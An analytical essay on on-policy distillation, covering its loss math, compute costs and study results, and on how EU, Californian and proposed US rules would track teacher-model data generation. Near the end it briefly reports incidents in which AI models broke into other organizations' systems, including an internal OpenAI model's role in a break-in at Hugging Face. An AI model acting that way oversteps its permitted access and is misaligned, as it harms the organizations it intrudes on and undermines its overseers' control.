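Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, print the probabilities for a real case. The question asks by what percentage revenue grew when it rose from $80 million to $100 million. The student subtracted 80 from 100 and was about to stop, without dividing the result by 80. Li and colleagues trained with forward KL, but their numbers also work for the reverse version. The last row lumps together all the tokens they don't list:

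| Next step | Student | Teacher | Contribution to reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.898 |
| Divide | 0.17 | 0.68 | −0.236 |
| Multiply | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.011 |
| Anything else | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.707 |

Most of the loss comes from the high probability the student assigns to stopping. Training reduces the total loss by moving probability from "stop" to "divide", and after training the student gave the correct answer, 25%.

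A cheaper version of the method looks only at the token that the student actually wrote:

score = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student stops, the score is ln 0.14 − ln 0.61 = −1.47, and training makes stopping less likely. If it divides, the score is ln 0.68 − ln 0.17 = +1.39, and training makes dividing more likely. Over everything the student might write, the scores average −0.707, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed. Scoring only what the student writes therefore pushes it in the same direction on average as computing the full reverse KL, though with more noise.

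### Why the teacher usually has open weights

The full loss needs the teacher's probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 numbers at each position. A less demanding version needs only one number per position, the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. Open-weight models supply both, but Zhou and colleagues note that GPT, Claude and Gemini return only text, which rules them out as teachers for the standard method.

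Zhou and colleagues propose a way around this. Their program finds ten points where the student is most uncertain and has the teacher write ten short continuations from each. It then rewards the student for writing text that resembles those continuations. A 4-billion-parameter student taught this way by Claude 4.5 Haiku averaged 74.9% on five mathematics tests, compared with 67.5% for one trained on Claude's full answers.

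But this workaround requires the teacher to generate text again. With continuations of 50 tokens, the paper's formula gives 5,000 tokens per problem, though its table lists 10,000. Ordinary distillation stores answers of about 8,000 tokens for the same problems. A company selling access to a closed teacher would therefore see about as much generated text with either method. Distilling with almost no teacher-generated text is possible mostly with open-weight teachers.

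### What the method costs

The best-known comparison of on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning is in Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained on teachers' written answers, and used only mathematics and programming questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
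| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Like DeepSeek's similar comparison, this one leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Alibaba also reports that distillation let the student solve problems it had previously failed in all 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not. The evidence is thin, because the gain was about one problem out of 30 on each year's AIME.

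Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the main result with a similar student. It first trained the student on 400,000 of QwQ's traces from OpenThoughts3, then gave it about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. It found that a teacher with 8 billion parameters worked slightly better than one with 32 billion, but it calculated the costs as if it had used the larger one:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | Teacher's FLOP | Student's FLOP |
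|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 stored traces | 60% | 8.5 × 10^20 | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10^19 | 8.2 × 10^19 |
| Or more stored traces, up to 2 million | about 70% (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10^21 | 1.5 × 10^21 |

On these figures, on-policy distillation used about a thirtieth of the compute needed to generate new traces and continue training on them, or a ninth if the traces already existed. The comparison relies on extrapolation because Thinking Machines Lab didn't train on two million traces.

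Xie and colleagues, at Apple and Duke University, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained specialist teachers from the same starting model as the student, then tried several ways of combining the specialists' skills in one model. On-policy distillation and ordinary training on stored traces reached almost the same accuracy, but on-policy distillation used 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours in training. When they revisited four published comparisons and tuned both methods properly, much of the reported advantage of on-policy distillation disappeared.

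The two results can be reconciled because they come from different comparisons. Xie and colleagues compared the cost of training, treating the writing of the traces as a separate one-time expense, and their teachers were closely related to the student. Thinking Machines Lab compared a short on-policy run with training on a very large amount of extra data. Together, the results suggest that the method can be efficient, but that a developer with good stored traces may not need it.

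In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a variant in which the original student writes all its answers before training starts, the teacher scores them once, and the student trains on the stored results. This beat standard on-policy distillation for 14 of 17 pairs of teacher and student and was up to 11.4 times faster. In one case, a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 18.3% to 57.4% on four mathematics contests, compared with 44.9% for the standard method. The variant does leave a dataset, but the student wrote all the text in it and the teacher added only numerical scores.

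### What a report would record

In the Thinking Machines Lab run, a count of the tokens the teacher generated would have been zero or close to it. Assuming two FLOP per parameter per token, the teacher used enough computing to read about 1.3 billion tokens. The true number may be lower, because long answers need some extra computing per token. A count of tokens processed would have included all the tokens the teacher read, and a count of GPU-hours would have included the computing used to read them.

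Li and colleagues show how widely such counts can differ. For their financial questions, they list 940,000 teacher queries and 120 million teacher tokens, or about 15 queries and 1,900 tokens for each of the 64,000 answers used in training. The student probably wrote very short programs, while the teacher also had to process the long financial report that preceded each one. On that reading, the teacher generated no text, scored about a million tokens and processed 120 million in the same 66 GPU-hours.

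One table in the paper calls the 120 million "generated teacher tokens", but the appendix defines them as positions for which the teacher computed probabilities. A company filling in a government form could easily make the same mistake and report 120 million generated tokens when the teacher had generated none.

Coding agents account for so many processed tokens that a large total would be weak evidence of distillation. A hosting provider could look for customers who send long texts, request token probabilities and want almost no text back. This pattern is more unusual, though people who test models may do the same.

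Developers can also reduce how many tokens the teacher processes. *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter* (2026) describes experiments that used 5% of the usual teacher input. In *BAS-OPD* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, scoring only selected answers cut the teacher's scored tokens by 84% but the time per training step by only 10%. GPU-hours are therefore harder to reduce than token counts, because most of the work in training is not the teacher's scoring.

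Much of that work is the student generating text. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that running three fixed models instead of a single teacher made each step only 20% slower, because the student's generation took most of the time. In the Thinking Machines Lab run, the student generated roughly as many tokens as the teacher processed, perhaps a billion. A duty to report every model's output would have covered those tokens, but the report would have shown only that a small model generated a lot of text, not that a teacher was involved. The rules would also have to specify whether text that a model produces during its own training counts as generation.

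Hosting providers can still see this method when it runs on their services. Thinking Machines Lab used Tinker, its own service for training open-weight models, which generates the student's answers and computes the teacher's probabilities. A company running such a service could report both. On private hardware, the owner would have to report them. Many runs are also small. Alibaba's 1,800 GPU-hours would take an eight-chip server about nine days, and *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) lists student training runs of 16 to 37 GPU-hours. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes free software for the method, tested on a single server with eight B200s.

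### What the student has to bring

On-policy distillation works badly when the student has too little knowledge. The teacher can only score what the student generates, so a student that never comes near a good answer gets little useful guidance. In an example from Li and colleagues, the student began with "divide" when the problem required subtraction. The teacher could lower the probability of what followed but could not change the first word, and the student still gave the wrong answer after training.

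On-policy distillation is poorly suited to teaching new facts, because a student is unlikely to write a fact it has never seen. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this with facts left out of the student's initial training and found that the student learned new skills but not those facts. Thinking Machines Lab likewise used ordinary training to teach a model about its internal documents, then used on-policy distillation to restore the model's ability to follow instructions, which had declined during that training.

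This is why both Alibaba and Thinking Machines Lab began with stored traces. In the Thinking Machines Lab run, writing those traces would have taken about ten times as much teacher compute as scoring the student's answers did. A generation report could therefore have covered most of the teacher's work if the traces had been new, but OpenThoughts had already published them. A developer can also start from an open-weight model that already follows instructions, as Zhao and colleagues did. They found that adding a round of training on the teacher's written answers made the final student worse.

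As with stored traces, the teacher has to suit the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that the two must reason in compatible ways, and that a teacher with higher scores may have nothing new to teach. Zhao and colleagues measure compatibility by comparing each model's 64 most likely next tokens. Standard on-policy distillation did best when the two lists largely agreed, with an overlap of about 89% in one successful pair. At lower overlaps, the student's answers often grew longer and drifted into text on which the teacher's scores were unreliable.

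Finally, the standard method requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary. If the teacher treats a word as one token and the student splits it into two, their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Zhou and colleagues mention methods that handle mismatched vocabularies, but the mismatch can still produce false disagreements. The simplest solution is to take both models from the same family. This rules out many pairs but still leaves developers enough options, since Qwen3 alone offers students with as few as 0.6 billion parameters and a teacher with 235 billion.

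## The EU AI Act: a duty on the developer who uses the data

If nobody can see a private server generate training data, a law can require whoever trains a model on that data to report it. The European Union's AI Act does this for general-purpose AI models on the EU market. When developers calculate the computing used to build a model, they may have to include the generation of its training data, even if they ran the teacher model on their own chips. They must also publish a summary of their training data, with a section on text from other models.

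The counting rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The July 2025 text of the guidelines is probably still current. In May 2026, it was the only version on the European Commission's web page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates the guidelines to April and July 2026, but it describes the same rules, and its July date is exactly a year late. EU lawmakers did amend the Act itself in May 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they did so because of problems such as missing technical standards, and the main effect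 was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems.

### Who has to count

Under the Act, the developer is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. This applies wherever they are based and whether or not they charge for the model. Uploading the weights to a public site, selling access to the model and copying it onto a customer's machines all count as putting it on the market. If a consortium develops the model, its coordinator usually counts as the developer. In a project like Prime Intellect's, the company would therefore be responsible for the student model, and the volunteers would not have to report anything.

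Someone who only makes a dataset has no duty under these rules. Most people who train student models on such datasets don't have one either, because they start from another company's model.

The European Commission treats a person who modifies a model as its new developer only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the modification must use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which for the 7-billion-parameter version comes to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP and puts the threshold at 2.7 × 10^23. Training OpenThinker3-7B, the OpenThoughts project's student, took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 1% of the threshold. The team would have had to train on about 6 trillion tokens to cross it. The compute that generated the data can't be added to the total, because for models of this size only compute that directly contributes to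 updating the parameters counts.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet this test, which it calls forward-looking. For now, the Act mainly covers developers who train a model from scratch using a teacher model. They are a small share of the people who distil open models, but they include the companies that make the strongest models.

### What counts as training compute

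The compute used to generate training data counts in only one test, which decides whether a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to decide whether a model is general-purpose, and does not count generation towards it.

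For the systemic-risk test, the Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex then makes several exceptions:

| Computing | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Training the student | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
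| Training the teacher | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Data-generation experiments that fail and whose results the developer discards | No |
| Testing the model's abilities and safety | No |

In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those ten. In the Open R1 run, the compute for R1's wrong answers would count too.

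Failed experiments are harder to classify. Suppose a developer generates ten datasets, trains a small model on each and keeps the best dataset. The other nine could be discarded samples, which count, or failed experiments, which don't. The OpenThoughts team ran more than a thousand trials of this kind, so the classification could make a large difference to a developer who works the same way.

Leaving out the teacher's training removes far more compute from the total. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 9,000 times as much as R1 used to generate Open R1's traces. There is a good argument for leaving it out, because otherwise every small student of a very large teacher would pass the threshold, and the Commission would receive notifications about models that run on a laptop.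 But the total is then a poor measure of the compute that went into the skills the student acquired.

The rule handles on-policy distillation better than a count of generated tokens would. In that method the teacher generates almost no text, but its scoring contributes to the student's capabilities, so the scoring falls under the general rule. The exception for reward models covers training them and doesn't mention running them.

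A developer who hosts an open-weight teacher can also do the calculation easily, because the number of parameters is public. A developer who buys text from a closed model has to guess that number.

### How much generation it takes to reach the threshold

With R1 as the teacher, reaching the threshold by generation alone would take:

10^25 FLOP ÷ (2 × 37 billion FLOP per token) ≈ 135 trillion tokens

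A cluster of 512 B300 chips, running at a third of the speed they reach in industry tests, would need about 32 months to generate that much. To finish in one month, the developer would need about 16,000 chips. A larger teacher would need to generate fewer tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 104 billion active parameters, would need to generate 48 trillion.

The Commission adds the compute used to generate training data to the compute used for training, so a developer can reach the threshold through the two combined. Generation usually adds little. Z.ai's 500 billion tokens of reasoning data for GLM-4.5 would take 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP to generate with a teacher of R1's size, or 0.4% of the threshold. That would make a difference only for a developer whose other training was already very close to the threshold.

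Reinforcement learning could add more compute to the total. The model generates answers throughout the process, and under the general rule the compute for generating them counts even without a separate teacher. A developer who uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning might therefore reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold even if the initial training run falls below it.

Developers must estimate their total compute before the main training run begins. If they expect to pass 10^25 FLOP, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. If they expect to stay below it, they must keep track of their compute in case later training takes them over. The notification must give the total to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. It doesn't have to list generation separately, so an official reading it might not learn how many tokens the developer generated or on whose machines.

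The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. This could cover a very strong student model regardless of its compute count. The students in published experiments are well short of that level.

### The Open R1 run under the two methods

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate compute. The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model performed. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

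FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × average utilisation

Applied to the Open R1 run, with its estimated 4.8 billion tokens and 32,000 to 53,333 GPU-hours, the two methods can give very different answers:

| Method | FLOP | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-based | 3.6 × 10^20 | 0.004% |
| Hardware-based, at 50% utilisation | 5.8–9.6 × 10^22 | 0.6–1.0% |
| Hardware-based, at 100% utilisation | 1.2–1.9 × 10^23 | 1.2–1.9% |
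| Either method, once the data is public | 0 | 0% |

The 50% figure comes from the Commission's worked examples, which are training runs. Training keeps chips much busier with arithmetic than text generation does. Hugging Face's chips ran at only 0.2% to 0.3% of their peak. If we use that utilisation instead of 50%, the hardware-based method gives the same answer as the other method.

The figure of 100% comes from a different meaning of "utilisation". Nvidia's standard monitoring tool displays "GPU utilisation" as the share of time the chip was running any program. A chip that generates text day and night would show close to 100%, even if it did very little arithmetic. The guidelines include the "average percentage of GPU utilisation" without stating which meaning applies. The formula is correct only if utilisation means the share of peak arithmetic.

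The result can also change with the peak speed and parameter count the developer uses. R1 ran with one byte per parameter, and an H100's peak speed for 8-bit numbers is about twice the 16-bit speed in the table, so using the 8-bit speed would double the hardware-based estimates. The guidelines' short formula for language models uses the total number of parameters and is meant for models that use all of them for every token. Applying it to R1's total of 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones would give a number 18 times too high.

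A careful developer should avoid these mistakes, because the Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30%. Developers also have good reason to avoid overestimating. Outsiders would find it harder to check the figures. A landlord or cloud company might know the GPU-hours but not how efficiently the chips ran, so its estimate for Open R1 could range from 3.6 × 10^20 to more than 10^23.

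None of this affects whether Open R1 passes the threshold, since every estimate is far below it, but it could matter for LAION's award of supercomputer time. If each node had four chips as fast as an H100, the 4.56 million node-hours would provide 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation, which is over the threshold, or 2 × 10^23 at 0.3%, which is 2% of it. If LAION publishes the data, anyone who trains on it counts none of the compute used to generate it.

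### The exemption for public data

The European Commission says it exempts public synthetic data because "it may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". This is convincing for ordinary web text, since a developer who trains on billions of web pages can't tell which of them a chatbot wrote, let alone which chatbot or how much computing it used.

The reason is much weaker for a dataset like OpenR1-Math-220k. Its publisher, Hugging Face, states which model wrote the answers and how many it wrote, so anyone can estimate the compute in a few minutes. If Hugging Face had trained a very large model on these answers, it would have known exactly what it had generated and still have been allowed to leave that compute out.

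This gives developers near the threshold an incentive to publish their synthetic data. A company with a total of 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, of which 5 × 10^23 went into private synthetic data, could release the data and drop below 10^25 without making the model any less capable. Rivals could then train on the data too, which will usually be enough reason not to publish it. The incentive is strongest when the data is bulky and not very valuable, such as rewritten web pages.

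The guidelines don't define "publicly accessible", so a developer might also try to get the exemption without giving much away. It could upload the data under an obscure name, or wait until it had finished training and no longer needed the head start. It is also unclear whether the exemption covers the compute used for discarded samples when a developer publishes only the good ones. The exemption covers the compute used to generate public data, and by the logic of the Commission's example, that includes the compute used for the 90 samples discarded to find the best ten.

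The incentive to publish has some merit, because a regulator can learn more from a published dataset than from a FLOP total. Anyone can count the dataset's tokens, read them and often find out which model wrote them. But publication also lets everyone train on the text, which is a strange thing to encourage if the aim is to keep track of dangerous capabilities.

The Commission could remove most of the problem by exempting public data only when someone else generated it. A developer knows which data it generated, even if it later published that data. Companies could still get around this rule by having a friendly lab generate the data, but the lab would have to be willing to keep quiet about it.

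### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it announced that its AI Office would begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. The office can now demand information, test models, order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

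The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests and quoted a Commission spokesman as saying the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation but are not one themselves.

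In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents in which their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also covers an open letter from three civil society groups, some researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about compute. The AI Office probably can't yet verify declarations about privately generated data.

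### What developers must disclose about synthetic data

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP excludes most developers, but every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. This includes developers of open-weight models, who are exempt from some of the other paperwork. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. One of the form's stated purposes is to let people find out whether a developer has used one model to train another, particularly by distillation.

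The form has a section for synthetic data that the developer generated, or had someone generate, to train directly on another model's outputs. The developer must tick yes or no and name any general-purpose models on the market that it used. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it must give some information, such as a general description of their training data if known. The section also covers feedback from AI models during reinforcement learning, so on-policy distillation probably belongs there. Models that only clean or label data are excluded. OpenThoughts would have to name QwQ-32B, which wrote its answers, but probably not GPT-4.1-mini for screening questions.

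Under the Act, a developer who ran R1 on its own machines for a week would have to name R1 publicly. No hosting provider could report as much about the same run, and the disclosure requires no hardware monitoring.

The form has no box for the amount of synthetic data. Developers report only the total amount of training text, by choosing one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Open R1's 4.8 billion tokens and a dataset two thousand times as large would fall in the same range.

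Teachers can also disappear from the form if the data passes through other hands:

| Source of the synthetic data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| The developer, or a company working for it, ran the teacher | The teacher's name, if it is on the market |
| A large public dataset | The dataset's name and a link |
| A smaller public dataset | A general description |
| A private dataset from a third party | Its name if publicly known, otherwise a general description |

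A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. For a developer who trained on 18 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off would be 540 billion tokens, so even FinePhrase, with 486 billion, would not have to be named. The OpenThoughts dataset, with about 14 billion, would have to be named only if the developer had used less than 470 billion tokens of public text in total, even though it might be the source of most of the model's ability to reason through a problem.

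The last row of the table would apply to the lab that bought logs of Claude conversations from data vendors. Under the EU's form, the lab might only have to disclose that it had obtained private text, some of it synthetic, and would not have to name Claude.

California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the developer of a generative AI system available to Californians to publish documentation about the system's training data. The developer must disclose whether it used synthetic data generation and may add what the data was for, but it doesn't have to name the model that generated the data or say how much it used. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That definition fits an invented set of patient records better than it fits R1's answers to mathematics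 problems, so some developers could argue that distillation isn't covered.

In another respect, AB 2013 goes further than the EU's rules. It applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system, including through fine-tuning that materially changes its performance. Training raised OpenThinker3-7B's score on a mathematics competition by 45 points, which would very likely count as material. A Californian start-up that offered such a student model to the public would probably have to disclose that it used synthetic data, while in the EU the model would be far below the threshold for modified models. California therefore covers many more student models than the EU, which exempts most of them, but it doesn't require developers to name the teacher as the EU does.

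### Who could check a developer's statement

The AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the European Commission says the office won't check whether particular content was used for training. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major companies were slow to comply and that their disclosures remained vague.

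A developer who wants to hide a teacher model can omit it from the disclosure. Researchers have studied whether the student model's writing would reveal the omission.

Models have recognizable styles. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing, and it still worked well after another model reworded or translated the texts. But the classifier identifies the model that wrote a text, and a student model's style is a mixture of its teacher's and whatever it learned before.

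In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tested the harder problem of matching a student model to its teacher. They trained small students on summaries, answers to questions and responses to instructions from several teachers. Shared words and phrases were an unreliable guide to the teacher. Grammatical patterns, such as putting two adjectives before a noun, worked better because students picked these up from their teachers. The method can only choose from a list of candidates, so it will pick the wrong teacher if the true one isn't on the list.

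Real student models also learn from more mixed sources than those in the experiment. R1's base model had learned from OpenAI answers on the web, so a student of R1 might resemble an OpenAI model even if its developer never used one. I would treat a match as a reason to ask questions, but not as enough evidence for a fine.

Open-weight teachers at least make the comparison easier. A regulator can download every plausible candidate and calculate the probability each one assigns to the student's answers. With a closed teacher, the regulator would need help from the company that owns it.

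Watermarks could provide stronger evidence. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split into two lists at each position, and the model slightly favours tokens from one list. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how often the favoured tokens appear. A student model that trains on enough of this text picks up some of the same preferences.

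In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed that, with access to a student model's weights, they could detect that it had trained on watermarked text even if only 5% of its training text was watermarked. The chance of such a result for a model that hadn't trained on watermarked text was below one in 100,000. This is far more convincing than a similarity of style, and it doesn't require a list of suspects.

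A developer who knows about the watermark can remove it. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that completely removed inherited watermarks. The first paraphrases the training data to target the watermark. The second identifies the student's inherited preferences and cancels them when the student generates text. The second method took little computation and preserved what the student had learned.

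Someone who runs an open teacher on their own machine doesn't need to remove the watermark. The program that picks each token usually adds it, and they can use a program that doesn't. The teacher's developer could instead train the model to produce watermarked text by itself. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is possible, but also that the model stops producing the watermark after further training on normal text, which anyone with the weights can do. Watermarks are therefore useful mainly to companies such as Anthropic that want to know who has copied their closed models.

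The AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content to help people recognize it when they encounter it. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's guidelines allow exceptions when the output is strictly technical, only a few professionals will see it, and it stays within the company. A private set of reasoning traces seems to fit that description well.

Ordinary records and witnesses may be more useful than any of these tests. The AI Office can demand information from a developer, and it has opened a secure channel for people who work with developers to report violations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers must keep technical documentation on their training data, computing resources and energy consumption, and hand it over on request. Developers of open-source models are exempt from this requirement unless the model poses a systemic risk. To escape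 detection, a false statement about a teacher model would have to match the purchase records, the server logs and what everyone on the team remembers.

### Models that never reach the market

The AI Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the EU market. If a company generated a trillion tokens with an open teacher, trained a student on them and kept it for its own research, the Act might never apply. The same goes for a developer outside the EU who clearly excludes the EU from the model's distribution. Intelligence agencies and criminals are even less likely to report the data they use.

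The Act's coverage of models that a company uses only internally is disputed. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A student model that answers customers' complaints would presumably qualify. A model that only helps engineers design the next model is a harder case, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they are placed on the market.

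No court has yet decided whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organization Apollo Research, examines four readings under which the Act could cover them, and the objections to those readings. Among the most complicated objections is the exception for scientific research and development. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house. Her example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, in which a model that OpenAI used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role.

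Even when the Act applies, the information tends to arrive late. The public summary is due when the model goes on the market, which may be months after the teacher finished generating the data. Only developers who expect to pass 10^25 FLOP have to tell the Commission sooner. A regulator who wants to know about large-scale generation while it is happening would have to get the information from whoever owns the chips.

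## The US computing-cluster proposal of 2024: a duty on the owner of the hardware

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a reporting duty for anyone who owned a very large cluster of AI chips, whatever they used it for. The proposal never took effect, and the cluster behind Open R1 was about 200 times smaller than its threshold. But with a low enough threshold, a duty of this kind could cover private owners who have no hosting provider.

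### Who would have had to report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, wrote the proposal to carry out President Biden's Executive Order 14110. According to the Federal Register (2024), its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from companies to find out whether American industry can supply the military. BIS argued that military suppliers would come to depend on AI models, so the government needed to know who was building them, how safe the models were and who had the hardware to build more.

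The proposal would have required anyone conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations to notify BIS by email every quarter. The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" a cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second, and to anyone planning either activity within six months. BIS would then have sent questions to be answered within 30 days. Owners with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before they could stop.

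The duty would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization set up under US law, including universities. A bank that bought a large enough cluster for its own use would have had to report it, although *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the proposal as a rule for AI developers and hardware providers. Covering such owners made the proposal much broader than the proposed customer-identification rule for cloud companies, which never took effect. A company that leased a whole cluster might also have had to report it, since BIS didn't define "possession".

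The executive order called for cluster owners to report the location and total computing power of each cluster. BIS's follow-up questions would have covered training plans, security, safety tests and who held the model's weights. Neither list included generated text or training data. BIS could still have asked about them, because its list was a minimum and ended with a broad category for national security concerns.

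Generating data with a finished teacher model would not have counted towards the 10^26 operations either. BIS defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, and a teacher that only generates answers isn't learning. Reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation are harder to classify, because the model being trained also generates text during training. The cluster trigger avoids this problem because it depends only on what the chips could do. The owner of a large enough cluster would have had to report it even without ever training a model on it.

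BIS collected some of this information once, through a compulsory survey of AI companies in January 2024. It took comments on the proposal until 11 October and had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. An online tracker still lists BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as a proposed rule. The Defense Production Act doesn't depend on the order, so a later president could try again as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

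### How Open R1's cluster compares

At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, the cluster trigger works out at:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 H100s

At 40% of its peak speed, a cluster of this size would finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. The second trigger therefore covers anyone with enough hardware to reach the first in a reasonable time. Hugging Face's 512 chips would need more than 15 years for the same run.

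| Hardware | Peak operations per second | Share of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GH200s (OpenThoughts' final dataset) | 1.6 × 10^16 | 0.02% |
| One server with eight B300s | 1.8 × 10^16 | 0.02% |
| 512 H100s (Open R1) | 5.1 × 10^17 | 0.5% |
| 768 H100s (Hugging Face's whole research cluster) | 7.7 × 10^17 | 0.8% |
| 512 B300s | 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.2% |

These figures use 16-bit arithmetic, but the proposal doesn't specify which kind to use. With 8-bit arithmetic, the trigger would fall to about 50,000 H100s. For the newer B300, it would be about 44,000 chips in 16-bit arithmetic and 22,000 in 8-bit.

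An owner could generate a great deal of text without reaching the trigger. Running R1 at a third of their speed in industry tests, 44,000 B300s would produce about 360 trillion tokens a month, enough to repeat the whole Open R1 run every 34 seconds.

The networking condition creates another gap, because an owner can split generation among chips that don't exchange data. OpenThoughts used 16 separate machines, and Hugging Face's groups of 32 chips didn't need to communicate with each other. Someone who wanted chips only for generation could buy slower, cheaper networking and stay outside the rule with any number of chips. A rule meant to cover generation would have to count all of an owner's chips, however they are connected.

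### How many owners a lower trigger would cover

A trigger of 5 × 10^17 operations per second would have covered the Open R1 cluster. The number of other organizations it would cover is hard to estimate because there is no complete public list of owners of clusters this size. As a starting point, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024.

Halving the minimum size often doubles the number of cities or companies that qualify. If clusters follow the same pattern, a trigger 200 times lower would cover about 3,000 owners instead of 15. The number of AI developers grows more slowly as the threshold falls. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, count fewer than 20 organizations that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and fewer than 40 above 10^24. If the number of cluster owners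 also only doubled with each tenfold reduction in the trigger, the lower trigger would cover about 75.

The true number is probably in between, because universities, banks and small cloud companies also own clusters but rarely train large models. A few hundred American owners seems a reasonable guess for 2024, and there are probably more now. A government could handle that many reports. But a single B300 server, which can now generate Open R1's traces in a few days, would still fall below the trigger. Covering those servers would mean lowering the trigger by almost another factor of 30, and the number of owners could then reach tens of thousands.

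### The objections about burden

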